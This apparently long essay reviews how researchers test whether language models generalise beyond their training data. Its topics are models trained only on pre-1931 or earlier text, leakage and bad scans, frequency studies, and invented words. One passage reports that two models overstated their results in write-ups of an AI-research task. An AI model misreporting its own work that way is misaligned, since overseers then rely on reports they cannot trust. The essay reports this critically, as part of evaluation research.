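Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compares it with a "modern twin", which has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on web pages.

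The two models scored about the same on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but talkie scored lower on tests of knowledge. Removing the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved that gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans and different subject matter explain the rest. The twin controls well for size and design, but web pages differ from old print in much more than their dates. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff.

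### Surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues also measured the probabilities talkie gives to descriptions of historical events. They used bits per byte, which is a text's total penalty divided by its length:

bits per byte = −(Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ) / (number of bytes),

where *p*ᵢ is again each token's probability and a byte is roughly one letter. Unlike perplexity, this allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers.

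The nearly 5,000 descriptions came from the *New York Times*'s "On This Day" feature and covered events from the 1840s to the 2000s. Talkie's surprise increased after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Talkie averaged 1.138 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.605 on later ones. Over a 100-byte description, the difference adds up to about 47 bits, which makes the text some 100 trillion times less probable. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, averaged roughly the same number of bits per byte for all periods, so the later events are not simply harder to describe.

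The increase is good evidence that the cutoff mostly worked. It is weaker evidence about whether talkie can anticipate later events, because descriptions of those events are full of later names and vocabulary, which alone would raise the figure. A better test of foresight would pair each real event with an invented one described in similar words and check which the model rates as more probable.

Luo and colleagues found that a historical model's surprise starts to rise shortly before its cutoff. This is probably because people go on writing about an event for decades, so a corpus that ends in 1930 contains much less about 1929 than about 1890. Some of talkie's forecasts also seem older than 1930. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days by 2026, although the fastest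 liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. A cutoff is the date of the newest text in the corpus, and most of the text may be much older.

Forecasts are also hard to grade. In response to a question about a second world war, talkie generated a forecast that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", along with a warning that a spark might be applied at any moment. An answer like this is partly right whatever happens. It also isn't a fabrication, because nobody could mistake a forecast for a report of fact.

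### Programming without computers

Levine and colleagues tested talkie and a series of smaller historical models on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises whose answers a computer can check. The exercises are in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991, and the prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each exercise, and its score was the share of exercises it got right at least once.

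The historical models did far worse than their modern twins, but improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt. Talkie gave the best of these answers. Its prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, and the task was to write the decoding function. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign.

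Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The number of attempts makes that hard to judge. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 63%. A model that only copied the nearest function with small random changes might therefore produce the minus sign by chance fairly often. It would help to know how many of the 100 attempts changed that sign and how many changed something irrelevant, such as the 5 or the 26. The answer counts as generalisation because no text from before 1931 contains Python, but nearly all of it came from the prompt.

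### Leaks and bad scans

Two flaws in historical text can distort these results. Temporal leakage, the presence of text from after the cutoff, makes a model look better at anticipating the future than it is, while bad scans make it look worse at everything.

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three laws of his New Deal. It could have guessed Roosevelt's name, since he was already governor of New York in 1930, but the names of the laws must have leaked into its training data. Talkie dated two of the three laws to 1935 instead of 1933. Levine and colleagues had used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but the model had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

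Text written after the cutoff can enter a corpus under an earlier date that looks correct. The Decoder gives the example of a book from 1925 whose 1960 edition has a new preface. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records for journals. These records may date a journal by its first volume, so all the later volumes pass the filter too.

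Later material can also reach a model through the training that turns it into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues took their first set of example answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles.

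Everything in talkie's corpus began on paper, so software had to transcribe scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The twin's web pages needed no transcription, so a low score for talkie can't be attributed to its cutoff without further evidence.

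Modern transcription systems based on language models read old print more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts into the transcripts. The team is therefore building its own transcription system for historical text.

### Models that stop in 1913 and 1875

Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Its corpus of 54 billion tokens consists almost entirely of books from Harvard's library. To keep modern language out of the later training as well, they limited each example answer to words from a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the".

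Several historical models were tested for leaks with questions about events from before and after each model's cutoff. Each question described an event, and the model had to explain it and give the year. The table shows how often each chat version gave correct information beyond the description, whether or not it got the year right. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained GPT-1900 on text from before 1900. TimeCapsule was trained on text from 1800 to 1875.

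| Model | Cutoff | Parameters (billions) | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.2 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

TimeCapsule's perfect score on leakage is weak evidence that it has no leak, because it also recalled almost nothing from its own period. Talkie's 0.9% leakage is about nine events out of 1,025, which is small for a study of averages but serious for a claim that a model has predicted a particular discovery. A leak can also stay hidden until the model has learned to answer questions. Before its chat training, talkie recalled only 8.8% of earlier events and 0.3% of later ones.

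Historical models are also at a disadvantage because testers write in modern English. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues removed the items that depended on modern life and had Claude rewrite others in the style of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie's score hardly changed. If the rewriting had simply made the test easier or harder, all the scores would have moved in the same direction. Testers of a model from 1913 therefore need a control question in the English of 1913, because a failure may come from modern phrasing.

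TimeCapsule is the most quoted of these models because of its response to the term "computer". In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) prompted it with terms that gained their modern meanings after 1875. For "computer", it wrote that "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied", which the paper shortens to a "hypertrophied lung". For "internet", it wrote "the sea, and the sea is its great enemy", and for "airplane", it produced a garbled phrase about something "quite useless in open air".

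Grigorian and Yaghoobian call this a logically constrained inference. In their account, the model went from computers to calculation, then to statistics of births and deaths, and then to diseased lungs. Only the lung appears in the output. About 7% of the documents in the corpus are medical, so the model may just have continued an unhelpful prompt with a common kind of sentence. The word "computer" also already existed in the nineteenth century, when it meant a person who does calculations. A control would be to repeat the prompt many times with "computer", with a familiar occupation such as "surveyor", and with a random string of letters. If lungs appeared equally often after all three, there would be no reason to attribute them to a chain of associations starting from "computer".

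Some text from after the cutoff may also remain in the training data. Grigorian and Yaghoobian report that no year after 1875 appears in their corpus, but a search for late dates would miss later text that contains no date. Luo and colleagues note that an early version of the model still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling a strong modern model to ignore everything after a certain date would be far cheaper. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on questions that the models answered correctly without the instruction, so that a failure would mean the model had used knowledge it was supposed to leave out.

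With a plain instruction, GPT-4o gave the answer appropriate to the cutoff on 64.7% of direct questions about a changed fact, and on 50.5% of questions where the later knowledge mattered only through its consequences. Telling the model to think step by step lowered the second figure to 25.1%, perhaps because the written steps brought up more facts from after the cutoff. Asai and colleagues had the model first restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact from before it, which raised the figure, but only to 66.4%.

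Better prompts wouldn't fix the design's basic weakness. In another test, Asai and colleagues set a cutoff date and asked whether a named event had ever occurred. The correct answer was "No" if the event came after the cutoff. The easiest way to get this right is to know when the event happened. A high score can therefore show that a model is good at using later knowledge to decide what to leave out, whereas a model whose training data ends in 1930 has no later knowledge except what leaked into that data.

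Researchers can also disguise the subject. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a modern 20-billion-parameter model had to choose which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's relativity reinterpreted what Lorentz had explained with an ether. The model was right 87% of the time when the episodes had their real names and 48% when the researchers replaced every identifier. Guessing would give 50%. Even with the identifiers replaced, the model got relativity right every time, because the formula revealed the episode.

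Memory of the history probably explains part of that drop, but not all. Accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, on the two of the five episodes that the researchers made up as controls. Ordinary names evidently helped the model even when it had no history to remember, so a disguise can remove useful meaning as well as block memory.

### Trying to rediscover relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on text up to 1911 to see whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hla tried something similar in the Machina Mirabilis project, using text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a journalist's summary of reporting by *Nature*, describes the result. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a person in a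 lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, producing phrases that sounded like physics without connecting the observations.

The one good answer should be treated with caution, because the person reading the outputs already knew what Einstein had found. Anyone who reads enough vague sentences about light with the photon in mind will probably find one that fits. A fairer test would fix the marking rules in advance and mix the outputs with answers from a model that never saw the clues. Giving a model only the relevant clues also does part of the discovery for it, because nobody in 1900 knew which of many odd results would matter.

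The failures are also weak evidence. Hla's published GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters and recalled only 13.5% of the earlier events in the test by Luo and colleagues, so it would be surprising if a model of that kind made a revolutionary discovery in physics. Larger models would make a better test. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned a model at the level of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) for that summer and estimated they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, however, Yakura and colleagues still counted talkie among the largest historical models.

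*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests testing AI systems on artificial worlds instead of history, by checking whether they can find each world's hidden laws. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues did this with a model trained on orbits. When given simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, the model produced a different wrong law for each system. Information from the future can't leak into such a world, and the researchers know the right answer. But Newton's law is in physics textbooks, so the same test would prove little about a model trained on text from the web.

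### Problems with no published answer

Questions that nobody has answered can test current models in this way without a historical corpus. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9%. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error.

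These are much stronger cases of generalisation than talkie's one-line programs, because a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. The main risk is that a proof already exists in an obscure paper or under another name, as with semantic duplicates in a benchmark. A literature search can reduce this risk.

Discoveries made after a model's training data was collected are mostly new answers to questions that people had already asked. In May 2026, for example, an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anyone who knows what points and distances are can understand the conjecture and what it means for it to be false. To understand general relativity, by contrast, people had to think of gravity as the curvature of space and time, and nobody had posed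 a problem expecting an answer of that form.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses this distinction to argue that language models can't invent theories. Deduction derives consequences from premises, and induction finds a general rule in many observations. Einstein had too few observations to reach the axioms of general relativity by induction, and he couldn't have deduced them, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed a third kind of reasoning, abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He thinks a language model given the axioms could plausibly have worked out their consequences, but that it is "structurally incapable" of formulating the axioms itself.

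The first part of this argument is a persuasive account of Einstein, but the claim about language models doesn't follow from it. The training corpus contains many examples of people proposing explanations, and Zahavy would need to show why a model can learn deduction from such text but not abduction. The small models whose arithmetic lacked zero never arrived at it, which fits his view, but they are a poor guide to systems many times their size.

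The Erdős result falls somewhere between the two kinds of novelty. 张 reports that Mullainathan calls it a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions to reach its answer instead of using brute force. Mullainathan adds that, unlike Einstein's leap, it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. But Einstein had existing ideas to work with too, since mathematicians had described curved spaces decades before 1911. The difference between a new answer and a new concept is therefore partly one of degree, and a tester should say which new definitions an answer needed, where they came from and whether they are useful elsewhere.

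### Why the number of attempts matters

The list of 372 problems shows that the model can produce new mathematics, but the 9% success rate is a better guide to its chance of solving a particular problem. That chance is probably lower for a famous problem that many experts have tried.

The rate also doesn't show how often, in the other 91% of cases, the model admitted that it had no proof and how often it wrote a convincing false one. False proofs do little harm when a program or a mathematician can reliably detect them, because the developer can discard them and keep trying. A system with a 1% chance per attempt will then probably succeed within 100 attempts, as in the Python test. Anyone who asks a model for a new theory of physics has no such checker, so 100 attempts with the same chance of success would leave them with many plausible answers, about one of which is right.

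In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models a harder problem. They had to invent a method of training AI as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and they could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Each model's score was its method's improvement as a percentage of the human method's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

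The low scores don't contradict OpenAI's results. A system that solves 9% of open problems has about a 91% chance of failing on any one of them, and Epoch AI's test had only one target. Experiments are also slower and noisier to check than proofs, so a model has fewer chances to correct a bad idea. The overstatements are perhaps more worrying than the scores, because a reader who relied on the write-ups would have counted two weak methods as successes.

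Contamination also means that a test like this is useful only for a short time. Two later models did better on Epoch AI's task, though neither fully solved it. They already knew of the human method, so the task no longer tested whether they could invent one.

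## Accuracy compared with how often a concept appears

Training a model with a known gap in its data is expensive, so many researchers start with an already trained model whose training corpus anyone can search. They count how often each test concept appears in the corpus, group the questions by count, and compare the model's accuracy across the groups. This method has the advantage of testing a model that learned from real text, where some concepts appear millions of times and others only once. However, the researchers can't choose which concepts are rare, and rare concepts also differ from common ones in other ways.

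### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared accuracy on quiz questions with the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when roughly 10,000 did. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number of mentions of only the subject or only the answer did not predict accuracy.

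The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the matching documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question. They also discarded questions with a count of zero, because the zeros were probably software errors, so their results cover rare facts but not facts absent from the training data.

They estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on the rarest questions. They based this estimate on a single family of models, so it is a poor guide to models trained on other data. Later research has found the same basic pattern, though. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviewed that research and concluded that larger models do better on average but persistently fail on rare knowledge.

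Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, measured the gap in three sizes of OLMo 2, using questions with four options.

| Parameters (billions) | Common entities | Entities that appear once | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86.5% | 53.6% | 32.9 |
| 13 | 87.7% | 60.9% | 26.8 |
| 32 | 92.2% | 68.2% | 24.0 |

Random guessing would give 25%, so the models seem to learn a lot from a single mention. But some of the questions are easy to guess. One worked example in the prompt asks for the architectural style of a church in Nainital, India, and offers Modern, Gothic, Baroque and Renaissance. Someone who had never heard of the church would probably pick Gothic. One control would be to ask the same questions of a model whose corpus doesn't mention these entities.

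To test facts absent from the training data, Ye and colleagues used events from after the models' release. The largest model scored about 44% on these, compared with 80–83% on facts from its corpus. However, they had kept only the questions that all three models got wrong in all 11 attempts without answer options. When they included the other questions, the score on one of the two question sets rose to 60.5%, while the other stayed near 42%. The paper's claim that accuracy on unseen facts stays below 50% therefore depends partly on how they chose the questions.

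The models had to pick an option, so the scores can't show whether they would abstain. Ye and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether their own answers were correct. The largest model's judgements were right 84% of the time on academic facts from its corpus and about 54% of the time on later events. They conclude that its ability to assess itself collapses on unseen material, but it may have had little such ability on either kind of question. The model had answered 83% of the academic questions correctly, so approving every answer would have scored 83%. On the later events, rejecting every answer would have scored 56%.

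### Arithmetic, exams and translation

Early results suggested that frequency matters for skills as well as facts. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. The model was over 20 percentage points more accurate when the first number was 24, which is more common in the training corpus, than when it was 23. With two worked examples in the prompt, it was more accurate on the most common tenth of first numbers than on the rarest tenth, by 77.6 points for multiplication and 16.8 for addition.

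Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well on common and rare numbers. But small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply, so some gap in accuracy would be likely even without copying. A fairer test would compare common and rare numbers of similar size and with similar factors.

Wang and colleagues found that scores generally rose with corpus counts on all four of their tasks, at least for models above 410 million parameters. They point out that the models may copy more when there is more to copy, or may learn a skill better from more relevant text. To separate these explanations, they measured the rank correlation between corpus and model probabilities. It was above 0.35 for TriviaQA, though a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in ranks. Within MMLU, the correlation was generally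 stronger for subjects that depend on stored knowledge than for those that need calculation or logic. Translation and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, showed no significant correlation.

The GSM8K result is weak evidence that the models had learned to reason, because they solved fewer than 5% of the problems. OLMo 2 is a better test. After reinforcement learning, the largest model in the study by Ye and colleagues solved 90.1% of the GSM8K problems it had trained on and 87.6% of those it hadn't. That 2.5-point gap is far smaller than the gap of around 40 points for facts. Familiar methods are usually enough to solve a new school maths problem, but an event from after the cutoff usually can't be worked out from the corpus.

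### Unseen pairs of familiar objects

CLIP models learn to match pictures with text by training on captioned pictures. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested these models on new combinations of objects. They selected items from two standard photo collections, choosing those whose objects all appear in a model's training data but never all together. The combinations are plausible because the photos are real.

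CLIP found the right picture among its first ten results about as often for unseen combinations as for seen ones. Its success rose with the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies,

*f* = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

where *f*ᵢ is the number of training pictures that contain object *i*. If a million pictures contain a dog and 100 contain a heron, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. Wiedemer and colleagues chose this formula because a model that recognises each object independently succeeds only if it recognises all of them, so the probabilities multiply. A rare object therefore limits success even when the other is very common.

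This is good evidence that CLIP learns about objects separately, but the task doesn't require it to understand how they are related. A model could find a picture of a dog chasing a heron without knowing which animal is chasing the other. If few of the test pictures contain a heron, it could even ignore the dog.

Some of the combinations may also be less new than they seem. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object only if both the caption and an image-tagging program mentioned it, so they would have missed a dog that the caption left out. They also counted a set of three objects as unseen even if the model had seen every pair from that set.

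### Grammar with and without the key phrase

Frequency can also affect how soon a model learns something. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* with pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. For each pair, they searched the training text for the phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference". They called a pair exposed if either version appeared and unexposed if neither did. They tested small models every 100 training steps, or about every 10 million tokens.

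In five kinds of grammar, accuracy on exposed pairs generally reached 80% 100 to 900 steps earlier than accuracy on unexposed pairs. A sixth kind showed no delay, and Muckatira and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. They also excluded any kind in which the unexposed pairs never reached 80%, so the finding that unexposed pairs eventually caught up is partly a result of selection.

To check whether the delay was due to chance, the researchers randomly divided the pairs into groups of the same sizes as the originals, 1,000 times. The random groups rarely produced such a long delay. But exposed phrases probably also contain more common words, and random grouping doesn't control for that.

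Exposure is also an imprecise label. It covers the whole training run, so a phrase may first appear after the model has passed the test. It also includes the incorrect version of a phrase, which may be correct in another sentence. For example, "student perform" is wrong in "The student perform" but right in "How did the student perform?". Even when a phrase did not appear in training, the training data contains many other sentences that follow the same grammar rule.

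### Facts a model half knows

The number of times a concept appears in a corpus doesn't measure how much a particular model has retained about it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested retention in Llama-3.1-8B using the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do. Each term has a code, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". Before any fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code if at least one answer was correct.

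The model was fine-tuned on 400 terms and tested on 400 others, of which it initially got 379 wrong. At some point during 20 passes through the training data, it gave the right code for 22 of those 379 (5.8%). It corrected its answers for terms it had latent knowledge of at about 14 times the rate for other terms (95% confidence interval 4 to 43). It also did better on terms whose codes appear often in biomedical papers, but the frequency of the term itself made no significant difference.

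These 22 cases are better described as recall than as generalisation, the term Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi use. The codes are arbitrary, so nobody could work out the number for "mitochondrion" from the word. The model had probably seen most of these codes in pretraining, and fine-tuning made them easier to retrieve. Fine-tuning also made other codes harder to retrieve. Of the 43 terms the model got right at the start, it later got 24 wrong at some point.

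Prior exposure seems to matter for learning new information too. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes models that continued pretraining on updated facts. How often an entity appeared in the original corpus was the strongest predictor of whether a model ever learned the updated fact.

### Other reasons for errors on rare concepts

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this using people's answers to a set of factual questions, and people did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. But they had the relevant text in front of them, so the check measured how hard an answer is to find in a text, not how hard it is to remember.

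Rare concepts also tend to be worse documented. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding paraphrases raised the share of biographical facts a model memorised from 9.7% to 96.6%. Ten varied descriptions of a concept may therefore teach a model more than a hundred copies of a single description. The CLIP result also mixes the effects of frequency and variety, because common objects appear alongside more kinds of other objects.

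Date is another possible cause, since concepts from shortly before the cutoff tend to be rare. When a concept appears during training may also matter, because models forget. The model in *LMEnt* (2025) learned and forgot facts throughout training, and it learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, all the facts absent from the training data are recent events and the questions come from different sources, so the gap is not due to absence alone.

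### Changing the corpus

An intervention changes how often a fact appears and keeps the question the same, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the result. Kandpal and colleagues removed the documents that matched a sample of questions and trained a second model on the rest. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents. This suggests that frequency affects accuracy, but they removed about 30% of the corpus, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps.

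In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled for the loss of text. They took a small model trained on English, continued its training on different versions of a Persian corpus, and tested each resulting model in Persian on the same 500 facts. Each question had five similar options, such as several Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

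| Change to the Persian corpus | Text removed | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Removed random sentences that named no subject or answer | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Removed sentences that named both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Removed all sentences that named the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Replaced sentences that named the subject with neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% |

Guessing would give 20%, and the English model scored 26.0% before it had seen any Persian. Removing random text made almost no difference, so the drops in accuracy in the other rows come from the missing information. Removing only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer was not enough, probably because neighbouring sentences can connect the two.

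In the last row, putting the names back in sentences without useful facts lowered accuracy further, perhaps because the model learned to repeat the neutral sentences. So a high count seems to help because more mentions usually bring more information, not because the name becomes familiar.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) swapped documents in short stretches of OLMo 2's training. Adding documents that named both parts of a fact helped the model learn that fact sooner and barely changed its accuracy on other facts. Removing such documents slowed learning but didn't stop it, possibly because the model had already seen similar documents. Learning stopped completely only when they removed every document that mentioned either part, which meant replacing 17–44% of the text in those stretches.

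Adding invented facts to the training data can show how much exposure a model needs to learn them, because the model can't have seen them elsewhere. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a model with about a billion parameters needed roughly 0.003% of its training data to learn the facts in one invented text reliably. At that rate, a trillion-token corpus would need about 30 million tokens on the text, although the share probably changes with model and corpus size.

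Researchers could test the CLIP result with a similar experiment, removing most of the heron pictures from the training data but keeping the same variety of objects alongside the remaining herons. If frequency is the cause, CLIP should do worse on unseen combinations that include a heron and about as well as before on the rest.

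## New words and rules explained in the prompt

A model can answer questions about a concept absent from its training data if the prompt explains the concept. A wrong answer then suggests that the model failed to learn from the prompt or to reason with what it learned. The prompt may supply the meaning of a word, a set of rules, or a word form such as a plural. The new information may also conflict with what the model learned in training, as with the misleading words in MAGNIFICO and the altered animals in ALCUNA.

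### Plurals of invented nouns

In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Berko's wug test to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek, and to 160 adults. They made 30 nouns in each of four languages by changing the first consonant of a real word, so "bottle" became "sottle" and "hospital" became "rospital". In the prompt, they gave one example ("glorp", "glorps"), described a sottle appearing in a garden, then another, and asked for the word for two of them.

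The models formed plurals about as accurately as people did. The invented nouns are so close to real ones that a model could get "sottles" by analogy with "bottles" without having a general rule. Nouns that resemble no real word would make a stricter test.

The main question was why the models did better in some languages than in others. They might do worse in languages with more complex grammar or with less training text. Pantelidou and colleagues scored complexity by how much a language relies on word endings and how many distinctions its grammar requires, and used the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of training text.

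| Language | Complexity score | Speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.29 | 1,500 |
| Spanish | 0.41 | 488 |
| Catalan | 0.42 | 8 |
| Greek | 0.49 | 12 |

Accuracy followed the number of speakers more closely than it followed complexity. It was higher in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek, but both explanations predict this. Their predicted rankings differ only in whether Catalan or Greek comes last.

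Spanish and Catalan make a more useful pair. They have almost the same complexity score, but Spanish has about 60 times as many speakers, and the models did better in it. However, the score covers the whole grammar, while the test covers only plurals, which are less predictable in Catalan than in Spanish. The invented "famí", for example, resembles "camí" (path), whose plural is "camins", with an *n* that the singular lacks. Harder plurals could therefore explain part of the gap. Pantelidou and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which ChatGPT-3.5 did better on German plurals than on English ones. Neither the difficulty of the plurals nor the amount of text explains this result, because English has simpler plurals and far more text online.

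### New Korean words

*KoAGE* mostly tests meaning. It collects 4,271 recent Korean words, dates each one, and compares words from before and after the cutoff of each of 21 models. For models with no published cutoff, it uses the release date. The table gives average accuracy for the 13 commercial models.

| Task | What the prompt supplied | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word | The word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% |
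| Define the word | The word and one sentence that uses it | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose the missing word from four options | A sentence with a gap | 91.1% | 83.3% |
| Identify how the word was formed | The word alone | 53.9% | 48.5% |
| Identify how the word was formed | The word and its definition | 57.2% | 59.3% |

Some words coined after a model's training cutoff are easy to work out from their parts. For example, 폭염거지 joins the words for "heat wave" and "beggar". Others are harder, such as 갑분싸, which keeps one syllable from each of three words and means a sudden awkward silence. Given only the word, the commercial models defined 19.5% of the most transparent of these words and 1.9% of the least transparent. This suggests that the models were combining familiar parts and that few of the words had leaked into their training data.

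One sentence of context raised accuracy on later words by about 20 points. The size of the gain is uncertain because only some of the words had a usable sentence, and because the automated judge was less reliable on definitions written from a sentence. It agreed with a human marker on 72% of those definitions, compared with 91% of those written from the word alone. There are also few later words to test the newest models on. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 41.5%, but the second figure comes from 53 words and has a margin of error of 13 points.

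The models were much better at choosing a word to fill a gap than at defining it. They chose correctly 85.9% of the time even when they had failed to define the word on its own. A model can choose correctly by eliminating the three unsuitable options, so a correct choice is weaker evidence than a correct definition that the model has learned the meaning.

Web search helped more than a sentence did. On 46 words that appeared after the cutoffs of all three models compared, Claude Sonnet 5 defined 11% from the word alone, 41% from a sentence and 63% with search. Search helps in a different way, because the model may find a page that explains the word. Even so, for nine of the words, none of the three models gave an exact definition.

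Models were told to write "don't know" instead of guessing, but that reply was scored as wrong, so the 11.1% figure doesn't show how often they abstained and how often they made up a meaning. At least some errors were confident misreadings. The abbreviation 내세가불 happens to split into the words for "afterlife" and "advance payment", and models read it that way instead of recovering the phrase it shortens.

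### Why a correct definition may not help

In the word-formation task, models had to say whether a word was formed by joining whole words, adding an affix, fusing fragments, shortening a phrase or some other means. Adding a definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points on words from after the cutoff but by only 3.3 points on earlier ones. The definition changed 12.0% of all answers on earlier words from wrong to right and 8.6% from right to wrong, compared with 18.0% and 7.2% on later words. KoAGE concludes that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to override with the correct definition.

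Redundancy is a simpler explanation for part of this, since a definition adds no new information if the model can already define the word. Among the earlier words, the definition added 0.2 points for those the model could already define and 5.3 points for those it couldn't. Redundancy could produce that difference without any resistance. But it doesn't explain why the gain on earlier words that the model couldn't define was only half the gain on later words. Perhaps a word can appear in training often enough for a model to learn the wrong structure for it without learning its meaning.

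Some of the remaining errors may also reflect unclear categories. When given the word's actual parts along with the definition, three leading models corrected only 20–31% of the words they still had wrong. The most persistent errors were concentrated in cases that human annotators also disagree about, such as whether a word is an abbreviation or a blend of fragments.

A stricter test of resistance would supply a definition that contradicts what the model learned in training, as MAGNIFICO did. KoAGE rarely creates such a conflict because it leaves out old words that have gained new meanings. One exception is 타코트레이드 ("TACO trade"), whose acronym looks like the ordinary word "taco" and can lead a model to the wrong meaning.

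### Familiar patterns with a different meaning

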